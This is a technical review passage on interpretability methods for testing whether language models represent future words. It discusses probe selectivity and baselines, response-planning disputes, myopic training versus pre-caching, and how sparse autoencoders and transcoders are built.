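Hewitt and Liang tie the random label to the token whose vector the probe reads. At a newline, that token is always the same, so every couplet would get the same label. For couplets, we can instead tie the label to the last word of the first line. For example, every couplet whose first line ends in "fright" gets the label "green", and every couplet whose first line ends in "pain" gets "dog". These labels are the same in both the training set and the test set.

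Suppose one probe gets 60 of 100 test couplets right on the real task and 55 on this control. Its selectivity is 5 points, and memorized word pairs could explain nearly all of its success. A second probe gets 58 and 20. It is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity of 38 points is much better evidence that it relies on something systematic in the hidden state. Even a probe that memorizes perfectly can only guess the control labels of endings absent from training. If 90 of the 100 test endings also occur in training and there are 20 equally likely labels, it will get at most $90+10/20=90.5$ right on average.

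A probe could have high selectivity even if the model's activations don't represent a specific future word. If the probe read only the sound of "fright" and predicted a common word that rhymes with it, it would still do well on real couplets and badly on random labels.

Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether the probe alone is responsible for success on a control task, because the task requires word identity, which is easier to find in some representations than in others. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what the probe has exploited.

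The right control also depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Studies of future words face a similar problem whenever they pool positions, because words are much more predictable at some places in a sentence than at others.

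### What the earlier text gives away

A control task tests whether the probe has memorized its labels. Baselines test whether something simpler than the hidden state predicts the later word equally well. A few hypothetical models show why more than one baseline is necessary.

If a model keeps repeating the same word, a probe will perfectly predict the word ten positions ahead, but so will always guessing the most frequent word. Comparing the probe's score with this baseline shows that the probe does no better than the guess.

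A probe can beat guessing from word frequencies even when the model needs no plan, as with Hanna and Ameisen's model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. If the model counts up to 98, guessing from frequencies is right about 2% of the time, whereas a probe can learn that the state at "6" goes with "12" three places later, and score 100%. A table of word pairs, which records what usually comes three places after each token, is a better baseline here. It also scores 100%, so the current token alone is enough to explain the probe's score.

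Now suppose a model continues a sequence by adding the last two numbers, as in 5, 8, 13, 21. A table of word pairs can't reliably predict 21 from "8", because the number two places later is 21 if a 5 came before the 8 but 22 if a 6 did. A probe on the state at "8" can still predict 21, because the model needs both 5 and 8 to write 13, and $5+2\times 8=21$. The probe therefore beats baselines that use word frequencies or word pairs, even though the model has only prepared its next token. Detecting this requires a baseline that reads the earlier text, in this case the last two numbers.

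Most published comparisons use only word frequencies, as in Ma and Rui's control on ordinary text, or word pairs, as in Pal and colleagues' bigram model. For couplets, a natural counterpart of the bigram model is a table of rhyme pairs. If half of all couplets whose first line ends in "fright" have a second line ending in "night", the table predicts the final word correctly for half of them without access to any hidden state. Ma and Rui mainly compare the newline with other positions, which shows where the information is easiest to read but not how much of it a rhyme table could provide.

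There is a reason why a text-only baseline can never be final. Let $x$ be the text so far, $h$ the hidden state and $y$ the later word. The network computes $h$ from $x$, and if it always picks its most likely token, $x$ also fixes $y$. Then

$$I(h;y)\le I(x;y)=H(y)$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the later word and $I$ is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The text already contains everything there is to know about its own continuation. Anyone can extract it by running the model. A hidden state therefore never contains *more* about the later word than the text does, but it may contain it in a form that a simple reader can use. This is all that a probe can demonstrate, and a fair baseline is a reader of the text that is about as simple as the probe.

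Such baselines can score high. Hewitt and Liang also ran their tagging probe on vectors from a network that had never learned to combine words in context. The probe scored 96.3%, almost as high as on the trained layers.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

If a probe's score holds up against every control and baseline, the hidden state contains the information in a form that is easy to decode, but the model may still not use it.

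Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes would find information that was useless for the task a network was trained on. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement.

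A probe trained to tell past from present tense scored 82.8% on one of these networks, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Making tense useless for the task barely affected how well a probe could detect it.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks from random vectors instead, both scores fell to about 63%. That was still above chance, and the network whose task didn't require tense encoded it about as well as the other network.

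A probe can detect information that a network's task doesn't require. In an artificial task that didn't involve language, a network had to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this information.

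These were small recurrent networks with narrow tasks. A language model predicts every kind of text, so it is hard to name a property of text that is never useful to it. But information that is useful at one position can go unused at another. A probe can read the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B, but the model probably doesn't use it there.

### A dispute about an animal

Researchers disagree about whether models plan whole responses, largely because information that a probe can read from a model may not be information that the model uses. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted properties of the coming response, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps and the answer to a multiple-choice question. Dong and colleagues conclude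 that a model exhibits "response planning" if a probe's predictions are non-trivial.

The paper's task closest to predicting a future word gives the model the first sentence of a children's story and asks for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. After an opening about a big car named Dependable, for example, the model wrote about a chatty parrot. A probe with one hidden layer had to predict which of four animals the model would introduce.

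The probes did better than random guessing in all eight models of the main experiment, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also did so when Dong and colleagues trained them on one collection of stories and tested them on another, so it is unlikely that they relied on quirks of a single dataset. They could still have relied on ordinary associations between a setting and an animal, because a story that opens at a pond will probably include a duck or a frog whatever collection it comes from. Dong and colleagues compared the probes with chance, not with a probe that read only the words of the first sentence, which would have shown how well such associations predict the animal.

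Dong and colleagues applied their trained probes at later points in the response and found that accuracy fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, a stretch of local writing and a final phase in which the plan becomes clear again. But they had trained the probes on states at the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have fallen because the probes transfer badly to the middle of a sentence.

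Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions, and the researchers infer that models plan more than they can report. The same gap would appear if the probes combined clues about length that the models themselves never combine.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment in an appendix. They had each model continue the first sentences of 1,000 stories and kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more. They scored a probe with 64 hidden units by macro F1. For each animal, this measure combines the share of the probe's predictions of that animal that were correct with the share of that animal's cases that the probe found. It then averages the results over the animals. Random guessing among the four would give 0.25 at most.

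On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first, close to the original result. It scored near 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

They then tested whether the models use the information the probe detects. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token with the one from the other prompt, at every layer at once. Whatever the probe had found at that position now came from the other story. The patch also forced the continuation to begin with the other story's first word.

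The models wrote the other story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30%, and some of those changes may be due to the new first word or to the general disturbance caused by the exchange. If the models had selected an animal by the end of the prompt and later retrieved it from that position, the exchange should have produced the other story's animal far more often.

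Hanna and Ameisen also argue from the text of the stories. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. "Small" and "curious" suit many animals, so even if the model had selected "fox" early, it did little to prepare for the word. This argument concerns backward planning and is weaker evidence than the patch, because a planned word needn't leave visible traces in such a short sentence.

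A defender of Dong and colleagues could answer that their definition of planning requires only that a probe succeed, that they name the causal question as a primary challenge for future work, and that nothing in the appendix contradicts the probe scores. On this point the dispute is about the word "planning", and Hanna and Ameisen have the better case, because under the weaker definition the model that counts in twos would be planning all of its future output.

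A defender could also argue that the patch was too narrow, because it replaced every layer at only one position. The original first sentence was still in place at the earlier positions, and the model could attend to it while writing. If several positions held the choice of animal, the unpatched ones could have restored it. Hanna and Ameisen similarly note that a strong effect might require changing several features together. Patching more positions would not easily settle this objection, because replacing the whole prompt is the same as running the model on the other story, and the animal would change whether or not there was a plan. A better test would remove only the information about the animal, at all positions.

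The choice of models also matters. Llama-3-8B, the only model from the original study that Hanna and Ameisen patched, responded more than the others they tested. They did not patch the original study's other models or examine its five other properties, such as response length.

The defence allows that the choice of animal may be spread over several positions, but it gives no evidence that it is. A simpler explanation is that the state at the end of the prompt reflects what the story is about, the probe predicts the animal from that, and the model picks the animal later from the story itself.

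### Three sources of a readable future

The same score can thus arise in different ways. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, a preprint from November 2026, offers a framework for separating them. It names three possible reasons why a probe can read a continuation from a hidden state:

- The state encodes facts about the environment from which the continuation follows.
- The model has computed the consequences of an action and stored the result.
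- The decoder, that is, the probe, has learned to reconstruct the continuation from other information.

A high probe score can have several explanations at once. In a couplet, the model may have copied the rhyme sound from the first line and already worked out the rhyme word, and the probe may also have memorized the word pair. Sion treats whether the information guides the model's choice as a separate question.

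Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it a description of a small network of states and rewards and had it choose between actions A and B. Sion then used a probe to try to identify a state two steps along the path the model had *not* chosen. This is a harder target than a future word because that state never appears in the answer.

In the planned test, the probe had to pick the right state out of six for both networks in a related pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from independent guesses. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's answer, but no hidden state, succeeded on 19.5%.

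The failure was partly due to the probe, which couldn't even identify states that the prompt linked directly to the chosen action. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one, but this holds only if the probe can detect what it is testing for. Sion therefore recommends positive controls, which check whether the probe can detect something known to be present.

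A better probe exposed the problem that the unchosen state could be reconstructed from the chosen one. Each network had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could identify the other by elimination. On the development data, this elimination procedure was right for 81.8% of pairs, while the probe aimed directly at the unchosen state was right for 68.8%.

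Sion then built matched pairs of networks to block the shortcut. Within each pair, the model's choice and the vectors the probe used to represent the two candidate states stayed the same, but the correct answer switched. A decoder that uses only this unchanged information must give the same answer for both networks and can be right about at most one, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. The probe reached 52.1%, indistinguishable from chance, although it passed its positive controls. When the changed part of the description came earlier, so that the candidates' vectors could differ too, accuracy was 70.3%.

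All the matched-pair work is exploratory and concerns one model, and Sion states that the results do not validate the framework. The idea is still useful for testing probes for future words. One could collect pairs of first lines that both end in "fright", where the model ends one couplet in "night" and the other in "light". A probe that reads only the earlier rhyme would predict the same word for both lines in a pair, so it could be right for at most half of the lines.

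Scoring such pairs as successes only when both answers are right, with chance set at one in four, can make a useless probe look good. A probe that has no information about the answers but always gives opposite ones for the two members of a pair will get both right half the time, twice the assumed chance rate. Sion found this flaw in the original plan through simulation and switched to scoring each network separately against 50%.

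A couplet probe that scored above 50% would have to be using information other than the earlier rhyme. That information might be the chosen word or the subject of the first line, since a line about a soldier and a line about a candle make different endings likely, even when both endings rhyme with "fright".

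## Why later words can be read at all: preparation or by-product

Even when a probe predicts a later word from the hidden state better than any simple model that sees only the text, its accuracy doesn't show why training put that information there. The information may be there for later positions to use, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, or because it already helps predict the next token, which they call breadcrumbs.

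At the line break after "fright", the next token is an ordinary opening word such as "and". Computing "night" does not help predict that word. A model is pre-caching if it computes "night" at the line break for use at the end of the line.

A courtroom scene in a story gives an example of breadcrumbs. Recognising the setting helps a model predict "judge" now and "verdict" ten words later. A probe could then guess "verdict" from the hidden state, even though the model computed nothing specifically to predict that word.

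A breadcrumb can also count as a plan. For example, a representation of "accountant" that helps the model predict "an" is a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition, but it can still be a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's.

### Training that ignores later positions

To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which drops the gradient terms for later positions ($j>i$) and keeps only those with $j=i$:

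$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_i$$

A myopic model still learns which earlier hidden states to attend to and what to copy from them. But training treats those states as fixed numbers, so an error at a later position cannot change how the model computes them. The model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but training does not reward it for pre-caching. The myopia gap, which is the myopic model's loss minus an ordinary model's loss, measures how much pre-caching reduces loss.

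Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task in which preparation clearly pays. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It must output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer $y_n$ is $x_n$. When it is on, the answer is a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs. A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ in its first layer at every position and adding up ten stored sines in its second. The sine of $x_n$ never helps with $y_n$, so computing it at position $n$ only prepares for later positions. Without this preparation, the second layer would have to compute ten sines at once.

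At $p=0.3$, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.26. Even at $p=0.01$, when a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. Linear probes could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from the ordinary model's hidden state after the first layer. A linear probe could hardly compute this value from $x_n$, because the two have almost no linear correlation.

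Multiplication gave a similar result. A transformer with GPT-2's architecture correctly computed 99% of products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number after ordinary training, and 26% after myopic training. Wu and colleagues also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to ten digits. The zeros are trivial to predict, so a model that can prepare for later tokens can use its computation at those positions to do so. Padding improved the ordinary model, which reached 99% on the longest products, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%.

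Ordinary language gave a much smaller gap. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 64-token passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search data:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading earlier states from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on a geometric average. It still achieved 94% of the improvement that comes from access to earlier positions. The model that took its earlier states from the ordinary one could use all its computation for the next token, yet it improved by only 0.02. GPT-2 therefore loses very little next-token accuracy by preparing for later positions.

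That supports the breadcrumbs explanation for most text, but an average over all tokens can hide preparation that helps on only a few of them. If a plan raised the probability of one word from 0.10 to 0.74, it would cut that word's loss by 2 nats. If only one token in 500 benefited this much, the average loss would fall by 0.004 nats.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, an open family of models, using sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary and myopic models widened with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. The researchers had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from normally trained weights. The experiment therefore measures what an ordinary model loses when it is switched to myopic training, and some of that loss may come from the switch itself.

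*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformer improves when prediction and preparation have separate computations. If breadcrumbs were the whole explanation, this separation would bring no benefit. The experiment inserted an extra token after every ordinary one. The model makes its predictions at the extra tokens, and distant later positions can attend only to the ordinary ones. Compared with a standard transformer, this lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

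Much of that gain comes from the extra step of computation. A control model had the same extra step but used the extra tokens both to make predictions and to keep a lasting record for later positions. Compared with this control, separating the two jobs lowered the loss by only about 0.02 at every size. So the jobs compete a little, but the competition doesn't appear to grow with scale in this comparison.

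### Direct, pre-cached and shared training signals

Wu and colleagues' two explanations leave out a consequence of using the same parameters at every position. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, therefore split the training gradient into three parts. They study a direction in the hidden state at one layer and one position $i$. Let $L_j$ be the loss of the prediction made at position $j$, and let $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ be the same loss when training treats that one hidden state as a fixed number. Then

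$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part changes the hidden state at position $i$ to improve the next-token prediction there. The pre-cached part changes that state to improve predictions at later positions. The shared part adjusts parameters to improve other computations without passing through the state at position $i$, but it still changes that state because the same parameters are used there.

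This last effect, circuit sharing, could also make a future word readable. A model might learn to find a rhyme because it has to predict one just before the end of a line. The same circuit could also run at the line break, where it doesn't help predict the next token. A probe would then find "night" at the line break even if no later position used it.

Rofin and colleagues tested the distinction between preparation and by-product on two small tasks. In Majority, a two-layer model reads ten random tokens and then predicts tokens drawn from the most frequent of them. In Conditioned Majority, it must predict the token that most often followed "A". While the model reads the random tokens, neither the running count nor knowing that the previous token was "A" helps it predict the next one.

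The study used myopic training to remove pre-caching, and separate parameters for the two halves of the text to remove circuit sharing. Probes found these features in the first half least reliably when both were removed, and more reliably when either was restored. On Conditioned Majority, ordinary models predicted the first answer token with 99% accuracy and myopic ones with 76%. The solution needs one layer to mark the tokens that follow "A" and another to collect them, but myopic training does not reward the marking.

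A feature that a model pre-caches doesn't have to represent a future word. It can represent a fact about the past that later positions look up, such as "the preceding token was A". A large myopia gap therefore shows that preparation is useful, but not that the model prepares particular words.

The shared part of the gradient contributed most in a transformer that Rofin and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They fitted probes for the contents of each square, then repeated the training run exactly, measuring at each step how far each part of the gradient moved the probes' readings towards their final values. For squares that did not affect the next legal move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74. The pre-cached contribution lay between 0.55 and 3.05, and the shared one between 2.93 and 9.91. These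 figures come from a single training run.

For language, they trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten runs was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, and it means the myopic models gave the correct token less than half as much probability.

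The result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that small models don't pre-cache, since these models were much smaller than GPT-2 and had fewer layers. But they trained for only 1,000 steps. A myopic model that learned more slowly would show a large gap at that point, and the gap might shrink with more training.

The probes decoded parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. In the ordinary models, the direct contribution to these features was much larger than the pre-cached one. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the story, to which pre-caching contributed more in the middle layers. Tracking the course of a story may therefore need more preparation than simple grammar, which apparently needs little.

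### Q(w), a ratio of later to immediate effects

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues devised a measure that needs only the finished one. They remove a feature $w$ from the hidden state at position $i$ and compare the model's predictions before and after. If $d_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions of the token at position $j$, then

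$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

The numerator of $Q(w)$ is the sum of the effects on later tokens, and the denominator is the effect on the next token. Under some simplifying assumptions, $Q(w)$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence on the feature near the end of training.

Suppose a feature for "accountant" is active at "is" in the sentence about financial records. With the feature, the model gives "an" a probability of 0.8 and "a" 0.2. Without it, the model gives each 0.5. The immediate effect is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)=0.193$. The text then continues with "an". With the feature, the model gives "accountant" 0.9 and "auditor" 0.1, and without it 0.6 and 0.4. The later effect is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)=0.226$. If no other predictions change after that, $Q(w)=0.226/0.193$, or about 1.2.

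Suppose that removing a rhyme feature at a line break changes the next-token prediction by 0.002 and the prediction of the rhyme word by 0.2, so its $Q(w)$ is 100. Both features represent a later word, but only the rhyme feature has a high ratio, because the "accountant" feature also affects the next token.

Rofin and colleagues computed $Q(w)$ for a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 15 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state from a few active features, out of 16,384 in this case. For each feature, they took texts in which it was strongly active, set it to zero where it peaked, and recorded the model's predictions over the next ten tokens. They dropped features whose removal had little effect anywhere, which left 14,565.

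Features whose automatic labels related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes of the ratio. A feature for "An" had a ratio of 0.011, so its effect was almost entirely immediate. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest ratio, 13,710.8.

Such an extreme value can result from a tiny immediate effect, even when the later effect is modest. If the next token is nearly certain, as it often is in code, removing the feature barely changes the model's prediction of it. An immediate effect of 0.00001 and a total later effect of 0.137 would give a ratio of 13,700. Rofin and colleagues average the ratio over texts, so one such text can dominate a feature's score.

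### What the look-ahead correlation supports

If pre-caching were the main reason that later words are readable, a look-ahead probe should rely on the features with high $Q(w)$. Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps from Gemma's hidden states to later tokens in the Pile, up to five tokens ahead. They count the token after the next as one ahead, which is distance 2 in this report. They then measured how close each feature's direction was to the directions that each map reads most strongly.

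The correlation with $Q(w)$ was negative at every distance, meaning that features with mainly immediate effects contributed more to look-ahead than features with mainly later effects. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, which is reasonable for the linear maps they tested. Breadcrumbs explain why a probe can often read a token or two ahead in ordinary prose even when the model has no plan.

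It is much weaker evidence about planned rhymes. The maps were trained on average text, where the most useful directions are those that help in millions of ordinary sentences. A few dozen rhyme features among 14,565 could matter greatly in couplets without visibly changing the correlation. Similarly, Ma and Rui's probes detected nothing eight tokens ahead in ordinary prose but could read the rhyme at about that distance in couplets.

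The maps also predict the token at a fixed distance. A pre-cached feature in code might matter whenever a bracket closes, which could be three or nine tokens later. Such a feature would have a high $Q(w)$ but be of little use to a map that always predicts the token three positions ahead.

Gemma 2 2B is small, so results from it may also not hold for larger models. Wu and colleagues found that the myopia gap grows with model size, and Hanna and Ameisen found more signs of planning in larger Qwen3 models.

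A low $Q(w)$ does not rule out planning of the "accountant" kind, where the later word is useful immediately. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested a probe in the style of Future Lens just before models wrote "a" or "an". In late layers, the probe's top five predictions included the word after the article about 90% of the time at best, far more often than they did for words after randomly chosen tokens in similar texts. This may be partly because the words after the articles were easier to guess, but the difference is what we would expect if models compute a later word most clearly where it helps with the next token.

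### Tasks that require looking further ahead

How much information a hidden state contains about later tokens should also depend on what the task requires. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks with short and long horizons, using small transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture.

They did not train a probe to predict later tokens. Instead, one network compressed the hidden states of the whole prompt, from every layer but the last, into one of up to 1,024 codes. Another compressed the final-layer state behind each generated token. They trained both networks to rebuild the states they compressed, and then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together to estimate the mutual information:

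$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose there are two prompt codes and two token codes, all equally common. If the prompt and token codes match 90% of the time for the first generated token, their mutual information is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2=0.368$. If they match only 60% of the time for a later token, it is 0.020. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide by the largest value in each comparison, so these values become 1 and 0.05.

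The first task was to continue strings from an artificial grammar, where mostly local rules determine the next symbol. The information was highest for the first generated token ($\tau=0$) and had fallen to about a fifth of that by $\tau=10$, which is distance 11.

In the path-finding task, the prompt lists a graph's connections in random order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. On four-node paths, the prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. On six-node paths, the code also carried high information about later nodes.

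Breadcrumbs are an unlikely explanation here. The first token of every answer is node 1, so knowing the intermediate nodes cannot improve the next-token prediction at the end of the prompt. The remaining explanations are pre-caching, circuit sharing, or a passive record of the connections, which already determine the possible paths.

Another comparison makes a purely passive record less likely. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. When the model wrote one correct path, the prompt's code carried 7.60 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The models evidently did some work to distinguish useful paths from useless ones, though much less clearly on long paths, where they solved only 60% of the problems.

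Training a model to predict several tokens at once raised accuracy to 85% and the ratio to 1.82 on long paths, but both were slightly lower on short paths.

The compressing networks are not given the later token as a label, so they cannot memorize it as a probe can. But they may discard information about a future word if it takes up only a small part of the hidden state, since losing it would barely affect the reconstruction. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They applied the horizon test only to grammars and graphs, so the fast decay in the grammar task doesn't show how far ahead a large language model looks when it writes a poem.

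## How sparse dictionaries are built and searched for future words

To train a probe, researchers must first choose what to look for. If they want to find the rhyme at the line break, they have to collect couplets and label them, but the model may store the rhyme in a form they didn't think to label. Researchers instead train a sparse dictionary to break a model's activations into thousands or millions of features, without specifying what any feature should represent. They then search for features that represent a word the model hasn't written yet.

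### More concepts than dimensions

A typical neuron in a model's MLP layers responds to several unrelated things, so researchers build a dictionary even though looking at the neurons directly would be simpler. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

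The hidden state in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, while the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, or about 111 tokens per dimension. At most 2,304 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, in magnitude. If the model represents "rabbit" with strength 10 along one direction, this typically shifts a reading along an unrelated direction by about 0.2.

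With 100 such concepts active at once, these errors partly cancel and add up to about 2, well below the signal of 10, but with 10,000 active they would add up to about 20 and exceed it. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time, which is why researchers look for *sparse* features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list $z$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from the list:

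$$z=f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines when a feature becomes active, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction the feature writes. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the dictionary to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large activations, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ must keep a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every column, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features.

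The function $f$ has three common forms:

- **ReLU** sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest.
- **JumpReLU** sets every score below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and keeps larger ones at full size.
- **Top-k** keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. Because this already limits the number of active features, it needs no penalty.

For a small example, take a hidden state with two numbers and a dictionary with three features, "rabbit", "habit" and "green". They write the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,-0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions, every entry of $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is −0.1, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is zero. If $h=(3,\,0.4)$, the three scores are 2.9, 0.3 and −2.22. ReLU removes the last one, and the decoder returns

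$$2.9\,(1,0)+0.3\,(0,1)=(2.9,\,0.3)$$

The squared error is 0.02 and the activations sum to 3.2, so the loss is $0.02+3.2\lambda$. Without "habit", the error would be 0.17 and the sum 2.9. Dropping that feature therefore lowers the loss whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

The three functions treat weak scores differently:

| Hidden state | Scores | ReLU | JumpReLU, $\theta=0.5$ | Top-k, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
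| (3, 0.4) | 2.9, 0.3, −2.22 | 2.9, 0.3, 0 | 2.9, 0, 0 | 2.9, 0, 0 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.4, 0.3, −0.72 | 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |

A future word that is still only a candidate may have a weak signal. JumpReLU can miss this signal entirely, and top-k can drop it when other features at that position are stronger.

Fitting three features into two dimensions also causes errors when features are active together. Suppose the model writes "rabbit" and "green" together, each with strength 2. Their sum is $(0.8,-1.6)$, and the encoder gives each a score of only 0.7 because the two directions partly cancel. The dictionary still identifies the right features but badly underestimates their strengths. If features like these are rarely active together, letting their directions overlap adds little to the training loss.

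### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input vector $h$, while a transcoder uses the input of an MLP layer to predict that layer's output. Their equations are otherwise the same, as Hanna and Ameisen set out.

A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream describes what the state at a position contains, whichever layer put it there. If attention has copied the sound of "fright" to the newline, training pushes the autoencoder to represent that sound, because it is part of the vector the autoencoder reconstructs. Training pushes a transcoder to represent the sound only if it affects the MLP's output. Transcoder features are therefore better suited than autoencoder features to tracing a computation, but less suited to listing everything a state contains.

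A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder covers all of them together. Its features read the residual stream at their own layer, but each can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, with $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activations there,

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

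where $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared errors over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. Multiplying the activation by the length of this vector prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. The tanh levels off at 1, so a very strong activation adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately strong one, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

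The cross-layer design makes a computation easier to follow. If the MLPs in layers 10, 11 and 12 all strengthen "rabbit", per-layer transcoders need three features to describe this, and a graph of the computation has to connect them. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature at layer 10 that writes to all three layers.

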